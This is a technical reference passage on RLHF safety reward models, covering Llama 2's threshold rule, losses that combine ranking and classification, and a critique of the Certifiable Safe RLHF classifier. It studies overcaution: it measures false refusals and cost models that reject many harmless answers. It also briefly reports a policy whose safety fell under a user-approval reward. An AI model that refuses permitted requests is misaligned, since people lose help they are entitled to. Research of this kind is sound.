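For most of the project, it hardly mattered where the scores fell on the scale. Up to the fourth version of the chat model, Touvron and colleagues used only rejection sampling, in which the policy generates several answers to a prompt and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example. This choice depends only on how answers to the same prompt rank. After that version, they added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy according to the score of a single answer per prompt.

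PPO needed one reward from two models, so the team wrote a rule that chooses between them:

- If the team had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit an unsafe response, the reward is the safety score.
- If the safety score is below 0.15, the reward is also the safety score, whatever the prompt.
- Otherwise the reward is the helpfulness score.

The rule applies to each response separately, whereas Safe RLHF limits average harm. The team then converted the chosen score back to its raw form and whitened it, which normally means rescaling a batch of scores to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A separate penalty kept the policy close to its starting point.

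In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how a Ponzi scheme operates and how its masterminds set it up, and the response explains both. It scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. If the prompt is tagged, the reward before whitening is −1.3, the raw form of 0.21. If it isn't, the response clears the safety threshold of 0.15 and the reward is 3.9, the raw form of 0.98. With a threshold of 0.5, the reward would have been −1.3 in both cases. Touvron and colleagues present this as the kind of unsafe response that they trained the chat model to avoid, but with the 0.15 threshold, it gets a negative reward only if the prompt is tagged.

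*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* reports that a threshold of 0.15 has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on the safety test set. That is, 89% of the responses scoring below it were unsafe, and it caught 55% of all the unsafe ones. The paper doesn't report the false-alarm rate, but these figures allow an estimate for this threshold. If 440 of 1,000 test responses are unsafe, the same share as in the full set of safety pairs, the threshold catches 242 of them. Those make up 89% of the responses below the threshold, so about 30 safe responses also fall below it, or about 5% of the 560 safe ones.

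The false-alarm rate at 0.5 must be at least as high, and is probably much higher. If safe and unsafe scores followed bell curves of equal width, a model with these figures would wrongly flag about a third of safe responses at the threshold where it caught 90.4% of unsafe ones. This estimate is rough because the real distributions may look quite different and the two sets of figures may come from different versions of the model. The team doesn't say why it set the gate so far below 0.5, but a high false-alarm rate at 0.5 would explain it.

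The precision figure also allows a weak test of calibration. If the safety score were a calibrated probability of being safe, at least 85% of the responses scoring below 0.15 should be unsafe, and 89% were. But if most of those responses scored close to 0, nearly all of them should be unsafe, so the result is also compatible with overconfidence. Touvron and colleagues call their reward models "well calibrated" based on a plot of average scores against human quality ratings on a seven-point scale. Like the similar plot in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, it doesn't compare probabilities with frequencies.

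The safety score always applies to tagged prompts, so the threshold matters only for untagged ones. But the team measured the threshold's precision on prompts that raters had written to provoke unsafe responses, and unsafe responses to ordinary requests are much rarer. If one in a hundred of these responses were unsafe and the recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, about nine in ten responses below the threshold would be safe, and PPO would steer the policy away from acceptable answers. The real share is probably lower, because a harmless answer to a harmless question should be easier to recognize.

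Touvron and colleagues provide some indirect reassurance in a separate experiment that varied the amount of safety data used in training. Even with all of it, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in the helpfulness test set. It refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that merely looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The experiment didn't vary the gate, so it can't show what the threshold contributed.

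A uniform shift in the scores would not have improved the gate, because the team could have got the same decisions from a comparison-only model by setting a different threshold after training. The auxiliary loss helps the gate only if it makes the model better at separating safe from unsafe responses. Comparing the precision of models trained with and without the loss, at a recall of 0.55, would show whether it does.

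### Later Llama models

Meta dropped much of this design within a year. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one reward model for different capabilities. Its training objective was the same as Llama 2's but without the margin, which had helped less and less as the data grew. The paper does not make clear whether the objective still included the auxiliary safety loss.

The Llama 3 team used this reward model for rejection sampling and then trained the policy with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward score, so the final stage had no score to gate. The team had also tried PPO, but found that it needed more compute for large models and performed worse. For safety, the team added adversarial and borderline prompts to the training data and tracked false refusals alongside violations. It also released a separate guard model, Llama Guard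 3, which cut violations in English by 75% when it filtered outputs, but increased false refusals by 25%.

A later experiment at Meta also used separate reward models. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 policy with one reward model for helpfulness, one for safety, and one that predicted whether users would react with a heart emoji. They trained the safety model on comparisons and mention no added classification term. Each model scored responses to its own set of prompts, with fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, so no score replaced another at a threshold. When they added the heart-emoji reward, the policy's safety scores fell.

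Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) lists light supervised fine-tuning, online reinforcement learning and light direct preference optimization as the post-training stages. It mentions safety data at each stage but doesn't describe a safety reward model or its loss.

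## When one score can satisfy both losses

Adding safety labels didn't harm the ranking in the Safe RLHF and Llama 2 experiments. The ranking loss's effect on classification is harder to judge, because accuracy measures only whether a score falls on the correct side of zero. A score that must also satisfy a ranking loss remains equal to the log-odds of an "unsafe" label only when the comparisons agree with the labels in a precise way.

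### The consistency condition

Take two responses to one prompt, A and B. Suppose that a share p_A of raters would label A unsafe, a share p_B would label B unsafe, and a share q would rank A as the more harmful of the two. The classification loss on its own is lowest when each score equals the log-odds of its label:

C(A) = log(p_A / (1 − p_A)) and C(B) = log(p_B / (1 − p_B)).

The ranking loss on its own determines only the gap:

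C(A) − C(B) = log(q / (1 − q)).

These are three equations for two unknown scores. They have a solution only if the gap between the label log-odds is also the gap that the comparisons require:

q = σ( log(p_A / (1 − p_A)) − log(p_B / (1 − p_B)) ).

The same scores can minimize both losses only if the share of raters who rank A as more harmful than B matches the share implied by their safe-or-unsafe labels. Suppose half of the raters call A unsafe and a fifth call B unsafe. The odds of an unsafe label are 1 to 1 for A and 1 to 4 for B. A's odds are four times B's, so the raters must rank A as more harmful by 4 to 1, or 80%. If they do, the same pair of scores minimizes both losses, but no pair can do so if the share is 70% or 90%.

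One procedure always satisfies the condition. One rater labels A and another, chosen independently, labels B. If exactly one response is labeled "unsafe", it counts as the more harmful. Otherwise, the process repeats with new raters. In each round, A is judged more harmful with probability p_A(1 − p_B) and B with probability p_B(1 − p_A). The ratio of these probabilities equals the ratio of A's odds of being labeled "unsafe" to B's.

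A rater who thinks two responses are both safe can usually still say which is worse. Raters also differ in how strict they are. Suppose they all agree on how harmful responses A and B are, and that A is worse, but one in ten puts the cutoff for unsafe between the two. Then every rater ranks A as more harmful, but the share who label A unsafe is only ten percentage points higher than the share who label B unsafe.

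Dai and colleagues propose treating a safe-or-unsafe label as a comparison with a virtual response on the boundary. Under this reading, the condition is the one the Bradley-Terry model requires of any three items. The odds that A beats B must equal the odds that A beats the boundary response divided by the odds that B beats it.

### An example that breaks the condition

In an example calculated for this reference with invented raters, 45% label response A unsafe and 35% label response B unsafe, but 90% rank A as more harmful. The log-odds of an unsafe label are −0.20 for A and −0.62 for B. This gap of 0.42 implies that about 60% of raters would rank A as more harmful, whereas 90% would require a gap of 2.20.

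If the ranking term and the two classification terms have equal weight, the total loss is lowest where its slope with respect to each score is zero:

σ(C(A)) − 0.45 = 0.90 − σ(C(A) − C(B))

0.35 − σ(C(B)) = 0.90 − σ(C(A) − C(B)).

The right-hand sides are the same, so A's probability must rise by as much as B's falls. The solution is C(A) = 0.22 and C(B) = −1.13. These scores imply a 55.6% chance that a rater would label A unsafe, a 24.4% chance for B, and a 79.4% chance that a rater would rank A as more harmful. Each is 10.6 percentage points from the true figure, as the equations require.

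The scores put A and B in the right order, but both label probabilities are wrong. A's score also crosses zero, so the cost model classifies A as unsafe although most raters called it safe. A larger weight k on the classification terms, like the constant in *Safe RLHF-V*, would reduce the shift. At k = 4, the optimal probabilities are exactly 50% for A and 30% for B, so A is classified as safe only if k is greater than 4.

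The size and direction of the error depend on the pair:

| Pair | Raters who label A and B unsafe | Share ranking A as worse, implied by the labels | Actual share ranking A as worse | Joint optimum for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 45% and 35% | 60% | 90% | 56% and 24% |
| Clearly unsafe | 98% and 97% | 60% | 90% | 99.4% and 95.6% |
| One of each | 90% and 10% | 99% | 90% | 84% and 16% |

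The ranking loss pushes the scores apart when raters are surer of the order than their labels imply, and pulls them together when raters are less sure, as in the last row. The clearly unsafe pair has the same mismatch as the borderline pair, but its probabilities move by only 1.4 points because the logistic function is nearly flat at such high scores. The distortion is therefore largest near a score of zero, where it is most likely to change a classification.

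Checking only the average probability would miss this error. Each comparison pushes one score up as hard as it pushes the other down, so at the optimum the implied probabilities still have the right average. In the borderline pair, the average is 40% both before and after adding the ranking loss. The error can be detected by comparing probabilities with labels at different score levels, or separately for responses that tend to win their comparisons and responses that tend to lose them.

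The calculation assumes that the network can give every response its own best score. A real network shares its weights across responses, and training on the comparisons may give it features that also improve its label predictions. How much the condition matters in practice is therefore partly an empirical question, and most of the relevant experiments come from search and advertising.

### Clicks as labels

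Search engines and advertising platforms need to rank items well for each user. Advertising platforms also need calibrated click probabilities, because these affect what advertisers pay. Classification losses give usable probabilities, but ranking losses often give a better order.

*Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) cites Sculley's combined regression and ranking (2010) as an early attempt to do both well. Sculley trained one model on the two objectives at once. On tasks that included click prediction, the combined model was often as good as the better of a ranking-only and a regression-only model. When the event was rare, adding the ranking objective sometimes also improved predictions of how often it occurred.

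Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models*, brought the idea to neural networks at Google. They showed that the missing zero can also make training unstable, because the average score can drift without limit. On one search dataset, they plotted a common ranking loss on an axis a thousand times as large as the one for their calibrated version. Penalizing large network weights didn't calibrate the scores and could hurt the ranking.

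They proposed three remedies:

- Train one score on a weighted sum of the ranking and classification losses.
- Give the network two output layers, one for each loss, and use only the classification output after training.
- Add a virtual item with a fixed score of zero to every list, and rank the real items against it.

With a pairwise ranking loss, the virtual item gives the same form of loss as Safe RLHF, but without the penalty on large scores. Yan and colleagues published it a year before Safe RLHF. They report nearly optimal results for both ranking and calibration, and Google deployed their methods in an advertising system.

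That success doesn't transfer directly to cost models, because in click data both training signals come from the same clicks. Item A ranks above item B when the user clicked A and not B, so the comparison is derived from the labels, as in the procedure with two independent raters. If clicks on the two items are independent, the consistency condition holds automatically. Users who click on nearly everything would break it, just as unusually strict raters do. In safety data, a comparison is a separate human judgment that may not agree with the labels.

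### A conflict in the loss itself

Many search engines use a listwise ranking loss, which is computed from all the results for a query together. The usual version applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each of these values by their sum across the list. Bai and colleagues point out that this loss conflicts with the classification loss even when both use the same clicks.

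Let P be the probability of a click on an item. The softmax loss is lowest when every score equals log P plus a constant, while the classification loss is lowest when every score equals log P − log(1 − P). For items with click probabilities of 90% and 50%, the best scores differ by 0.59 under the softmax loss and 2.20 under the classification loss. For probabilities of 2% and 1%, they differ by 0.69 and 0.70. The conflict is therefore slight for rarely clicked items and serious for common outcomes, such as unsafe responses in the first round of Safe RLHF.

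Their solution is to convert each score into a probability with the logistic function before computing its share of the list. Scores that give the correct click probabilities also give the correct shares, so both losses reach their minimum together. They tested this on public search datasets, where the label says whether a document is relevant to a query:

| Training loss | Ranking quality, Web30K | Calibration error, Web30K | Ranking quality, Yahoo | Calibration error, Yahoo |
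|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.4626 | 0.1216 | 0.6852 | 0.1807 |
| Softmax ranking only | 0.4578 | 0.5503 | 0.6993 | 0.2472 |
| Classification and softmax | 0.4665 | 0.1509 | 0.7008 | 0.1852 |
| Classification and compatible ranking | 0.4680 | 0.1275 | 0.7050 | 0.1550 |

Ranking quality is NDCG@10, which scores the order of the top ten results and equals 1 when the order is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies in groups of documents with similar predictions.

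Even the conflicting combination ranked documents better than the ranking loss alone. The same was true on a third dataset, Istella, and in the Safe RLHF ablation, so a classification term apparently helps a network learn the order. But adding the softmax loss to the classification loss raised the calibration error on Web30K from 0.1216 to 0.1509. Given the worked example, we would expect a good order with distorted probabilities, although the distortion here comes from the form of the loss rather than from the raters.

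Part of the difference may come from how Bai and colleagues chose the models. They picked the classification-only model with the best probability predictions and the combined models with the best rankings. The models trained with the two combined losses are easier to compare because both were chosen for their rankings. The compatible loss had about 16% less calibration error than the softmax combination on Web30K and Yahoo, and 11% less on Istella, where only 3.7% of documents are relevant. A smaller gain on Istella is plausible because the conflict is weaker when positive labels are rare.

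Bai and colleagues also tested both combinations on YouTube Search, giving the ranking loss a weight of only 0.001. Compared with classification alone, the softmax combination improved the top-ten ranking by 0.15% but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of click prediction, by 0.37%. The compatible loss improved the ranking by 0.13% and click prediction by 0.22%, though its classification loss was 0.03% higher. In a live test against the existing system, the compatible loss raised the share of clicks from search by 0.66%, and YouTube adopted it.

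### Two outputs for each item

*Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2022) objects to the weighted sum because it makes one number represent both the probability of a click and the probability of ranking first. The paper's model, which Alibaba uses for display advertising, gives each item a click score and a non-click score. The predicted click probability is the logistic function of the click score minus the non-click score.

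The ranking loss raises a clicked item's click score relative to the click scores of the other items in the session, and an ignored item's non-click score relative to the other items' non-click scores. By the formula of Bai and colleagues, the click score then tends toward log P plus a constant, and the non-click score toward log(1 − P) plus another constant. Their difference is the log-odds of a click plus a constant, which the classification loss can set to zero. The additional output therefore removes the conflict between softmax and classification.

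On Alibaba's own data, Sheng and colleagues trained on 1.8 billion examples and tested on 30 million:

| Training loss | Ranking quality | Predicted clicks divided by actual clicks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.6642 | 1.12 | 0.0021 |
| Pairwise ranking only | 0.6710 | 25.0 | 0.4517 |
| Weighted sum on one score | 0.6673 | 1.13 | 0.0024 |
| Two scores | 0.6705 | 1.10 | 0.0018 |

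Ranking quality here is roughly the chance that an ad a user clicked scores higher than one the same user ignored. The ranking-only model ordered ads well but predicted 25 times as many clicks as occurred. The weighted sum corrected the overprediction but achieved less than half of the ranking improvement. The two-score model kept nearly all the improvement and was slightly better calibrated than the classification-only model.

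The advantage was smaller on public data. On the Avazu advertising dataset, calibration error was 0.0042 with classification alone, 0.0068 with the weighted sum and 0.0065 with two scores. The two-score model had the best ranking but not the best calibration, so some trade-off remained.

Ranking quality also depended on which ads were compared. It was 0.6705 when comparisons stayed within a user's session, which averaged 6.8 ads, and 0.6654 when they covered everything in a training batch. In a five-day live test, the two-score model increased the click rate by 4.4% and revenue per thousand ads shown by 2.4% over the classification-only system. Sheng and colleagues didn't run the weighted sum in the live test, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the second score.

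Some developers leave the ranking loss out of the probability model. In *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker*, Hallman of eBay calls a pairwise model's scores "individually meaningless" and uses only the rank it gives each item. A small logistic regression combines this rank with a classification model's score, and the combination improved the live click rate without reducing ad revenue. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) instead recalibrates a ranking model's scores after training, using a function that preserves their order.

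A compatible loss can reconcile the two objectives only if the data are consistent. In the example with 45%, 35% and 90%, the conflict comes from the raters' judgments, so changing the form of the ranking loss wouldn't remove it. Separate outputs for labels and comparisons would let each fit its own data, as in the two-layer design of Yan and colleagues. The developer would then have to choose which output to use to train the policy.

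### Ranking and rating heads

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reward models for language models two heads, which are small output layers on top of shared features. The ranking head learns from comparisons between responses, using the usual ranking loss. The rating head learns to predict absolute ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, using squared error. The paper is about the general quality of responses, and safety is only one category in its tests.

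The consistency condition doesn't apply because no output has to satisfy both losses. The heads affect each other only through their shared features. The comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts and responses, whereas the Safe RLHF loss needs both kinds of judgment for the same responses.

RewardBench, a public test set of response pairs, measures how often a reward model prefers the better response. Zhang and colleagues report these ranking accuracies for models built on the two-billion-parameter Gemma:

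| Head and number of comparisons | All categories, trained alone | All categories, trained jointly | Safety, trained alone | Safety, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking head, 400,000 | 68.2% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 78.8% |
| Ranking head, 40,000 | 64.2% | 71.0% | 66.2% | 81.1% |
| Rating head, 400,000 | 50.6% | 63.6% | 46.1% | 61.5% |
| Rating head, 40,000 | 55.8% | 65.4% | 57.4% | 75.8% |

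(A rating head trained alone saw no comparisons. The number in its row shows which joint model it is paired with. The ratings came from a set of 240,000 responses graded by GPT-4 in the larger setting and from 20,000 responses with human ratings in the smaller one.)

Joint training helped both heads. The ranking head gained more when comparisons were scarce, and its largest gain was on safety. But every jointly trained model also had more data than the single-head models, so the gains combine the effects of extra judgments and a shared network.

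A control experiment by Zhang and colleagues partly separates the ratings' effect on shared features from their value as a separate score. They trained a ranking model and a rating model separately and averaged their scores, then tested best-of-N sampling on prompts unlike the training data, using a larger reward model trained on human preferences to judge quality. The average did worse than the ranking model alone, apparently because the rating model was weak. The ranking head of a jointly trained model did much better, and about as well as the average of that model's two heads. In this case, the ratings were more useful for shaping the shared features than as a separate score.

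RewardBench tests only whether responses are ranked in the right order, even when the scores come from the rating head. The improvement from 57.4% to 75.8% on safety therefore doesn't show that the head's ratings were accurate, or that any threshold on them would separate acceptable from unacceptable responses.

Zhang and colleagues do offer a theoretical link between rank and absolute quality. Under assumptions that include a positive correlation between the comparisons and the ratings, they prove that

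average rating ≥ c × ranking score − ε,

where c and ε are constants. A high ranking score would thus guarantee a minimum average rating, which is what a developer would want from a threshold. But the guarantee is only useful if ε is small, and the theorem doesn't establish that. The proof assumes that the features are bounded, so the outputs of the trained heads are bounded too, and some large enough ε would make the inequality true for any such pair of heads. A higher ranking score also raises only the guaranteed minimum, so the response with the higher score can still have the lower rating.

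### A distribution over grades

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each grade from 1 to 9. The reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response, and the grade probabilities are those it assigns to the nine digits as its next word. To predict a comparison, the method computes the chance that a grade drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the other response. The reward is the average grade under the distribution. Like Zhang and colleagues' work, the paper concerns quality in general.

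Comparisons alone can train the model. Quality labels add an absolute standard by linking "bad" to grades 1 to 3, "normal" to 4 to 6 and "good" to 7 to 9. But when a pair has one good and one bad response, every grade in the good range beats every grade in the bad range, so training doesn't favor a 9 over a 7 for the good response. The method therefore widens the permitted combinations of grades enough that training again raises the better response's grade and lowers the worse one's.

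A distribution over grades can satisfy labels and comparisons that a single score can't. Suppose the lowest grades mean "unsafe", and take the earlier example, where 45% of raters label response A unsafe and 35% label B unsafe. If the grades are drawn independently, only A is unsafe in 29% of draws and only B in 19%. In the other 52%, both responses are safe or both are unsafe, and their finer grades decide which is worse. The model can therefore fit any probability from 29% to 81% that A is worse, whereas a single score allows only 60%. It still can't reach the 90% in the example, because it draws the grades independently, while a strict rater is likely to be strict about both responses.

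Quality labels had a mixed effect on ranking in the experiments. With a 32-billion-parameter model, they raised accuracy on a benchmark of verifiably correct answers from 66.1% to 67.3%, but lowered it on RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%. The paper attributes the drop to noise in the labels, which were generated by an AI system and then given simple manual corrections. The drop may also occur because the labels compete with the comparisons, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

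The work is unusual in measuring calibration. It groups the grades into the three quality levels and compares the model's confidence with labels that GPT-4o and humans had checked:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Language model before reward training | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| Trained on comparisons | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| Trained on comparisons and quality labels | 90.90% | 5.18% |

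These accuracies differ from the models' RewardBench ranking results, so they probably refer to the three quality levels. If so, the labels made the model better at judging absolute quality and better calibrated, even though its ranking accuracy on the same benchmark fell. The table has no model that combines a ranking loss and a classification loss on one score, so it can't show whether the distribution itself improves calibration. A low error for three broad levels also doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities for individual grades.

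Experts chose two further sets of 100 responses each as clearly good or clearly bad. On these sets, the labels moved most scores into the 7 to 9 and 1 to 3 ranges. This is a useful check on the scale, but the sets left out borderline responses, where labels and comparisons are most likely to conflict.

The labels helped more consistently in role-playing, where the training set contained 31,000 examples with finer manual annotation. The test had 500 questions with five to ten responses each, and the models also trained on general comparisons without quality labels:

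| Measure | Single score, comparisons only | Grades, comparisons only | Grades with quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 73.8% | 74.4% | 75.8% |
| Highest-scoring response is good | 51.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Highest-scoring response isn't bad | 54.3% | 56.1% | 59.3% |
| Lowest-scoring response is bad | 86.0% | 87.8% | 89.9% |

Even with the quality labels, the highest-scoring response was bad for about 41% of the questions. For some of these questions, every available response may have been bad, and the developer would know to reject them all only if their scores were low.

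## A classifier without the ranking loss: the CS-RLHF experiments

Labels and comparisons can pull a score in different directions, and a developer can avoid this by dropping the comparisons. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for doing so. Its method, CS-RLHF, replaces the Safe RLHF cost model with an ordinary safety classifier and also changes the penalty for harm in policy training. The paper gives a theoretical reason, that comparisons outnumber labels, and a practical one, that the Safe RLHF cost model rejects harmless answers. The theoretical argument fails for the loss that Dai and colleagues published. The practical evidence is stronger, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking loss.

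### More comparisons than labels

A prompt with n responses has n safety labels but n(n − 1)/2 possible comparisons. Pandit and colleagues argue that the ranking terms therefore dominate the labels as n grows. Among safe responses, the ranking loss raises the scores of the more harmful ones. If it raises them enough, a safe response could score above zero, and the cost model would classify it as unsafe.

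They illustrate this with five responses to one prompt, which give ten comparisons but only five labels. They conclude that, with one score held fixed at −0.9, the ranking terms can raise the score of a second safe response above the threshold between safe and unsafe.

The example counts each label once. In the Safe RLHF loss, a response's label counts again in every pair that contains the response. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which builds on Safe RLHF, restates the loss in the same way, with both safety labels in the term for each pair. The number of label terms then grows as fast as the number of comparisons:

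| Responses to a prompt | Comparisons | Label terms, each label counted once | Label terms in Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 9 | 36 | 9 | 72 |

Pandit and colleagues' argument would apply if a developer instead ranked many responses to each prompt and added a single label term per response.

### Checking the five-response example

The difference in counting is enough to reverse the result. The following calculations were made for this reference and don't appear in the paper.

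Suppose that the second safe response, with score C, has m comparisons with less harmful responses, all at −0.9, and that its label counts w times. The comparisons push its score up and the label pushes it down. The two balance when

m · σ(−0.9 − C) = w · σ(C).

At C = 0, each comparison pushes up with a strength of 0.29 and each copy of the label pushes down with a strength of 0.5. Two comparisons can therefore overcome one label, but not two copies of it. Among five responses, m can be at most 4:

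| Comparisons pushing the score up | Score if the label counts once | Score if the label counts in every comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.46 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.70 | −0.45 |

With the Safe RLHF weighting, the second safe response settles at −0.45 no matter how many of these comparisons it appears in, because each one adds a copy of the label. A comparison with a more harmful response also adds a copy of the label, but it lowers the score further.

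Safe RLHF treats the more harmful response in a pair as the winner, but a further appendix in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* appears to reverse this convention. A ranking loss that raised the score of the less harmful response would oppose the labels in every pair with one safe and one unsafe response. With all terms weighted equally, both scores in such a pair would settle at exactly zero. Under the Safe RLHF convention, the ranking loss and the labels agree on these pairs and push the two scores apart, so a conflict that depends on the reversed order is not evidence against the Safe RLHF loss.

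### When a safe response can still cross zero

Holding one score at −0.9 is also artificial, since training can lower that score too. When all scores can move, every safe response scores below zero at the optimum under the Safe RLHF weighting, provided that the labels are fixed, the comparisons form a consistent order, and raters never rank a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one.

To see why, suppose that some safe responses did, and take the one with the highest score (or, if several tie, the least harmful of them). Every less harmful response has a lower score, so each comparison with one of them pushes this response's score up with a strength below 0.5. Each of these comparisons also adds a copy of the "safe" label, which pushes the score down with a strength of at least 0.5. Comparisons with more harmful responses also push it down, as does the penalty on large scores. Lowering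 the score would therefore reduce the loss, so the scores weren't optimal.

With a penalty of 0.01, the optimal scores for two safe responses to the same prompt are about −2.5 for the more harmful one and −5.5 for the other, neither of which is close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Without the penalty, the same conclusion holds even if each label counts only once. If all the scores have the right signs and are in the right order, spreading them further apart brings the total loss arbitrarily close to zero. A safe response that scores above zero has a label loss of at least 0.69, so the total loss can't approach zero with such a response.

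The problem returns when these conditions fail. Real raters disagree, so a response that most of them call safe can end up on the wrong side of zero, like the one whose score moved from −0.20 to 0.22 in the earlier example. A low weight on the labels can have the same effect if the loss also penalizes large scores, because the penalty keeps the scores near zero and the ranking loss spreads them to either side. In the pair of safe responses above, the more harmful one crosses zero if each label term has less than about 6% of the weight of the ranking term.

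Generalization is the larger uncertainty. A network can't choose every score independently, and no labels constrain its scores for responses to a new prompt. A cost model might learn which of two answers is worse more reliably than it learns the boundary between safe and unsafe. The algebra doesn't rule this out, so it has to be tested experimentally.

### The replacement classifier

Pandit and colleagues trained their cost model on 2,500 prompts and responses with safety labels and no comparisons, whereas Safe RLHF used about 95,000 pairs over three rounds. The CS-RLHF cost model applies the logistic function to a single raw score to estimate the probability that the response is unsafe, with a cut-off of 0.5.

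An earlier version of the paper describes a smaller dataset of about 1,500 examples. A human expert wrote and labelled about 900, language models such as GPT and DeepSeek generated another 200 that people then reviewed, and about 300 came from the Safe RLHF data. The examples include jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into harmful answers), role-playing, ordinary requests, and educational questions about sensitive subjects. The team included safe answers with alarming words in them because it believed existing cost models reacted to the words and ignored the meaning.

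CS-RLHF uses a different labelling rule from Safe RLHF. An answer is unsafe if it contains information that could help someone cause harm or break the law, whatever the user's stated purpose. A question about how servers get hacked might come from a criminal or from someone defending a network, and the answer gets the same label either way. Safe RLHF's 14 categories also covered offensive language.

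Pandit and colleagues started with the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They retrained only its last six layers and added a small output layer. They had also tried the base version, but chose the chat version because it refused complex adversarial requests more reliably.

The classifier reached 98% accuracy on only 48 held-out examples, 27 safe and 21 unsafe. The published figures correspond to a single false alarm. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least this well in about one such test out of 25.

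### Similar precision, different recall

A larger test used 1,000 responses from a policy trained with Safe RLHF. Both cost models marked each response safe or unsafe, and humans then checked the responses marked safe. A model's precision is the share of the responses it marked safe that humans confirmed were safe, and its recall is the share of all safe responses that it marked safe.

| Cost model | Marked safe | Confirmed by humans | Precision | Recall |
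|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 | 90.8% | 77 to 100% |
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 91.5% | 9 to 12% |

(The recall ranges are calculated from the counts. At least 714 responses were safe, and at most 928 were, since the humans rejected 72 of those that the CS-RLHF model accepted.)

The earlier version of the paper reported the same pattern with 100 prompts. The new model marked 76 responses safe, and the humans confirmed 73 of them. The Safe RLHF model marked only 11 safe, and the humans confirmed all 11.

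The Safe RLHF cost model thus rejected at least 628 responses that humans considered safe. Its overall accuracy can't have been higher than 36%, whereas marking every response safe would have been right at least 71% of the time. Dai and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 86% for their unified cost model. Somewhat harder prompts are unlikely to explain a drop of 50 points, which suggests that something was wrong with the cut-off, at least for these responses.

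A misplaced cut-off would explain the recall. If a cost model orders responses well but scores nearly all of them above the cut-off, it accepts only the few safest. Raising the cut-off would recover most of the other safe responses.

The precision figures suggest that this explanation is incomplete and that the Safe RLHF model also ranked the responses less accurately than the CS-RLHF model. A model that accepts only the safest tenth of the responses should make very few mistakes among them, but the Safe RLHF model was wrong about 8 of the 94 it accepted. The CS-RLHF model accepted 786, about eight times as many, with almost the same precision. If the Safe RLHF model's threshold were loosened until it also accepted 786, its precision would probably fall below 91%.

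The evidence for a worse order is weak, though. With only 94 responses, the older model's true precision could plausibly lie anywhere from 84% to 96%. Some of the errors may also be borderline cases on which the judges would disagree, which would limit any model's precision. A direct measure of order would be the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe response has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. Pandit and colleagues report neither the AUC nor ranking accuracy for either cost model.

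### An unexplained scale

The paper prints thirteen examples with scores from both cost models, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means more harmful. Five of them are:

| Request | Answer | Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing time at an airport | Reading, people-watching, music | 0.586 | 0.018 |
| Detecting poison in a forensic investigation | An outline of laboratory methods | 0.598 | 0.020 |
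| Picking a lock in a novel | A claim that it isn't realistic, and advice to call a locksmith | 0.800 | 0.005 |
| Smuggling information past surveillance in a dystopian story | Codes, encrypted messages, secret meetings | 0.839 | 0.994 |
| A good place to commit a murder | A refusal | 0.985 | 0.076 |

Pandit and colleagues take such scores as evidence that the Safe RLHF cost model is sensitive to keywords, but a general upward shift in its scores explains them better. All thirteen of the model's scores are above 0.5, the lowest being 0.586, including the score for the airport answer, which contains nothing alarming. The lock-picking answer does fit the keyword explanation, because it uses the vocabulary of burglary without giving any help.

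Of the thirteen answers, only the one about smuggling information is labelled unsafe. A cut-off of 0.835 would reject it and accept eleven of the twelve harmless ones. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single unsafe answer and from examples selected as illustrations, but it shows how much the verdict on the older model can depend on the cut-off.

The refusal to the murder question is the exception. No single cut-off would classify both it and the one unsafe answer correctly, because the refusal has the higher score. A refusal can have a high score and still rank below every harmful answer to the same question. The labels should correct this, but here they evidently didn't. Scoring a harmful answer to the murder question would show whether the cost model at least ranks the refusal below it.

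*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also doesn't explain how the older model's raw scores, which have no fixed limits, were converted to numbers between 0 and 1. If the conversion used the logistic function, a raw score of zero becomes 0.5, so the cut-off is in the right place. The lock-picking answer would then have a raw score of 1.39, clearly on the unsafe side.

Another common conversion linearly rescales the observed scores to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the raw scores ran from −20 to 10. Zero would become 0.67, and a raw score of −2, which the cost model classifies as safe, would become 0.6. A cut-off of 0.5 would then reject responses that the original model accepts. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, but it would explain why nearly all scores are above 0.5 and very few responses are accepted. Readers could check this if the raw scores were published.

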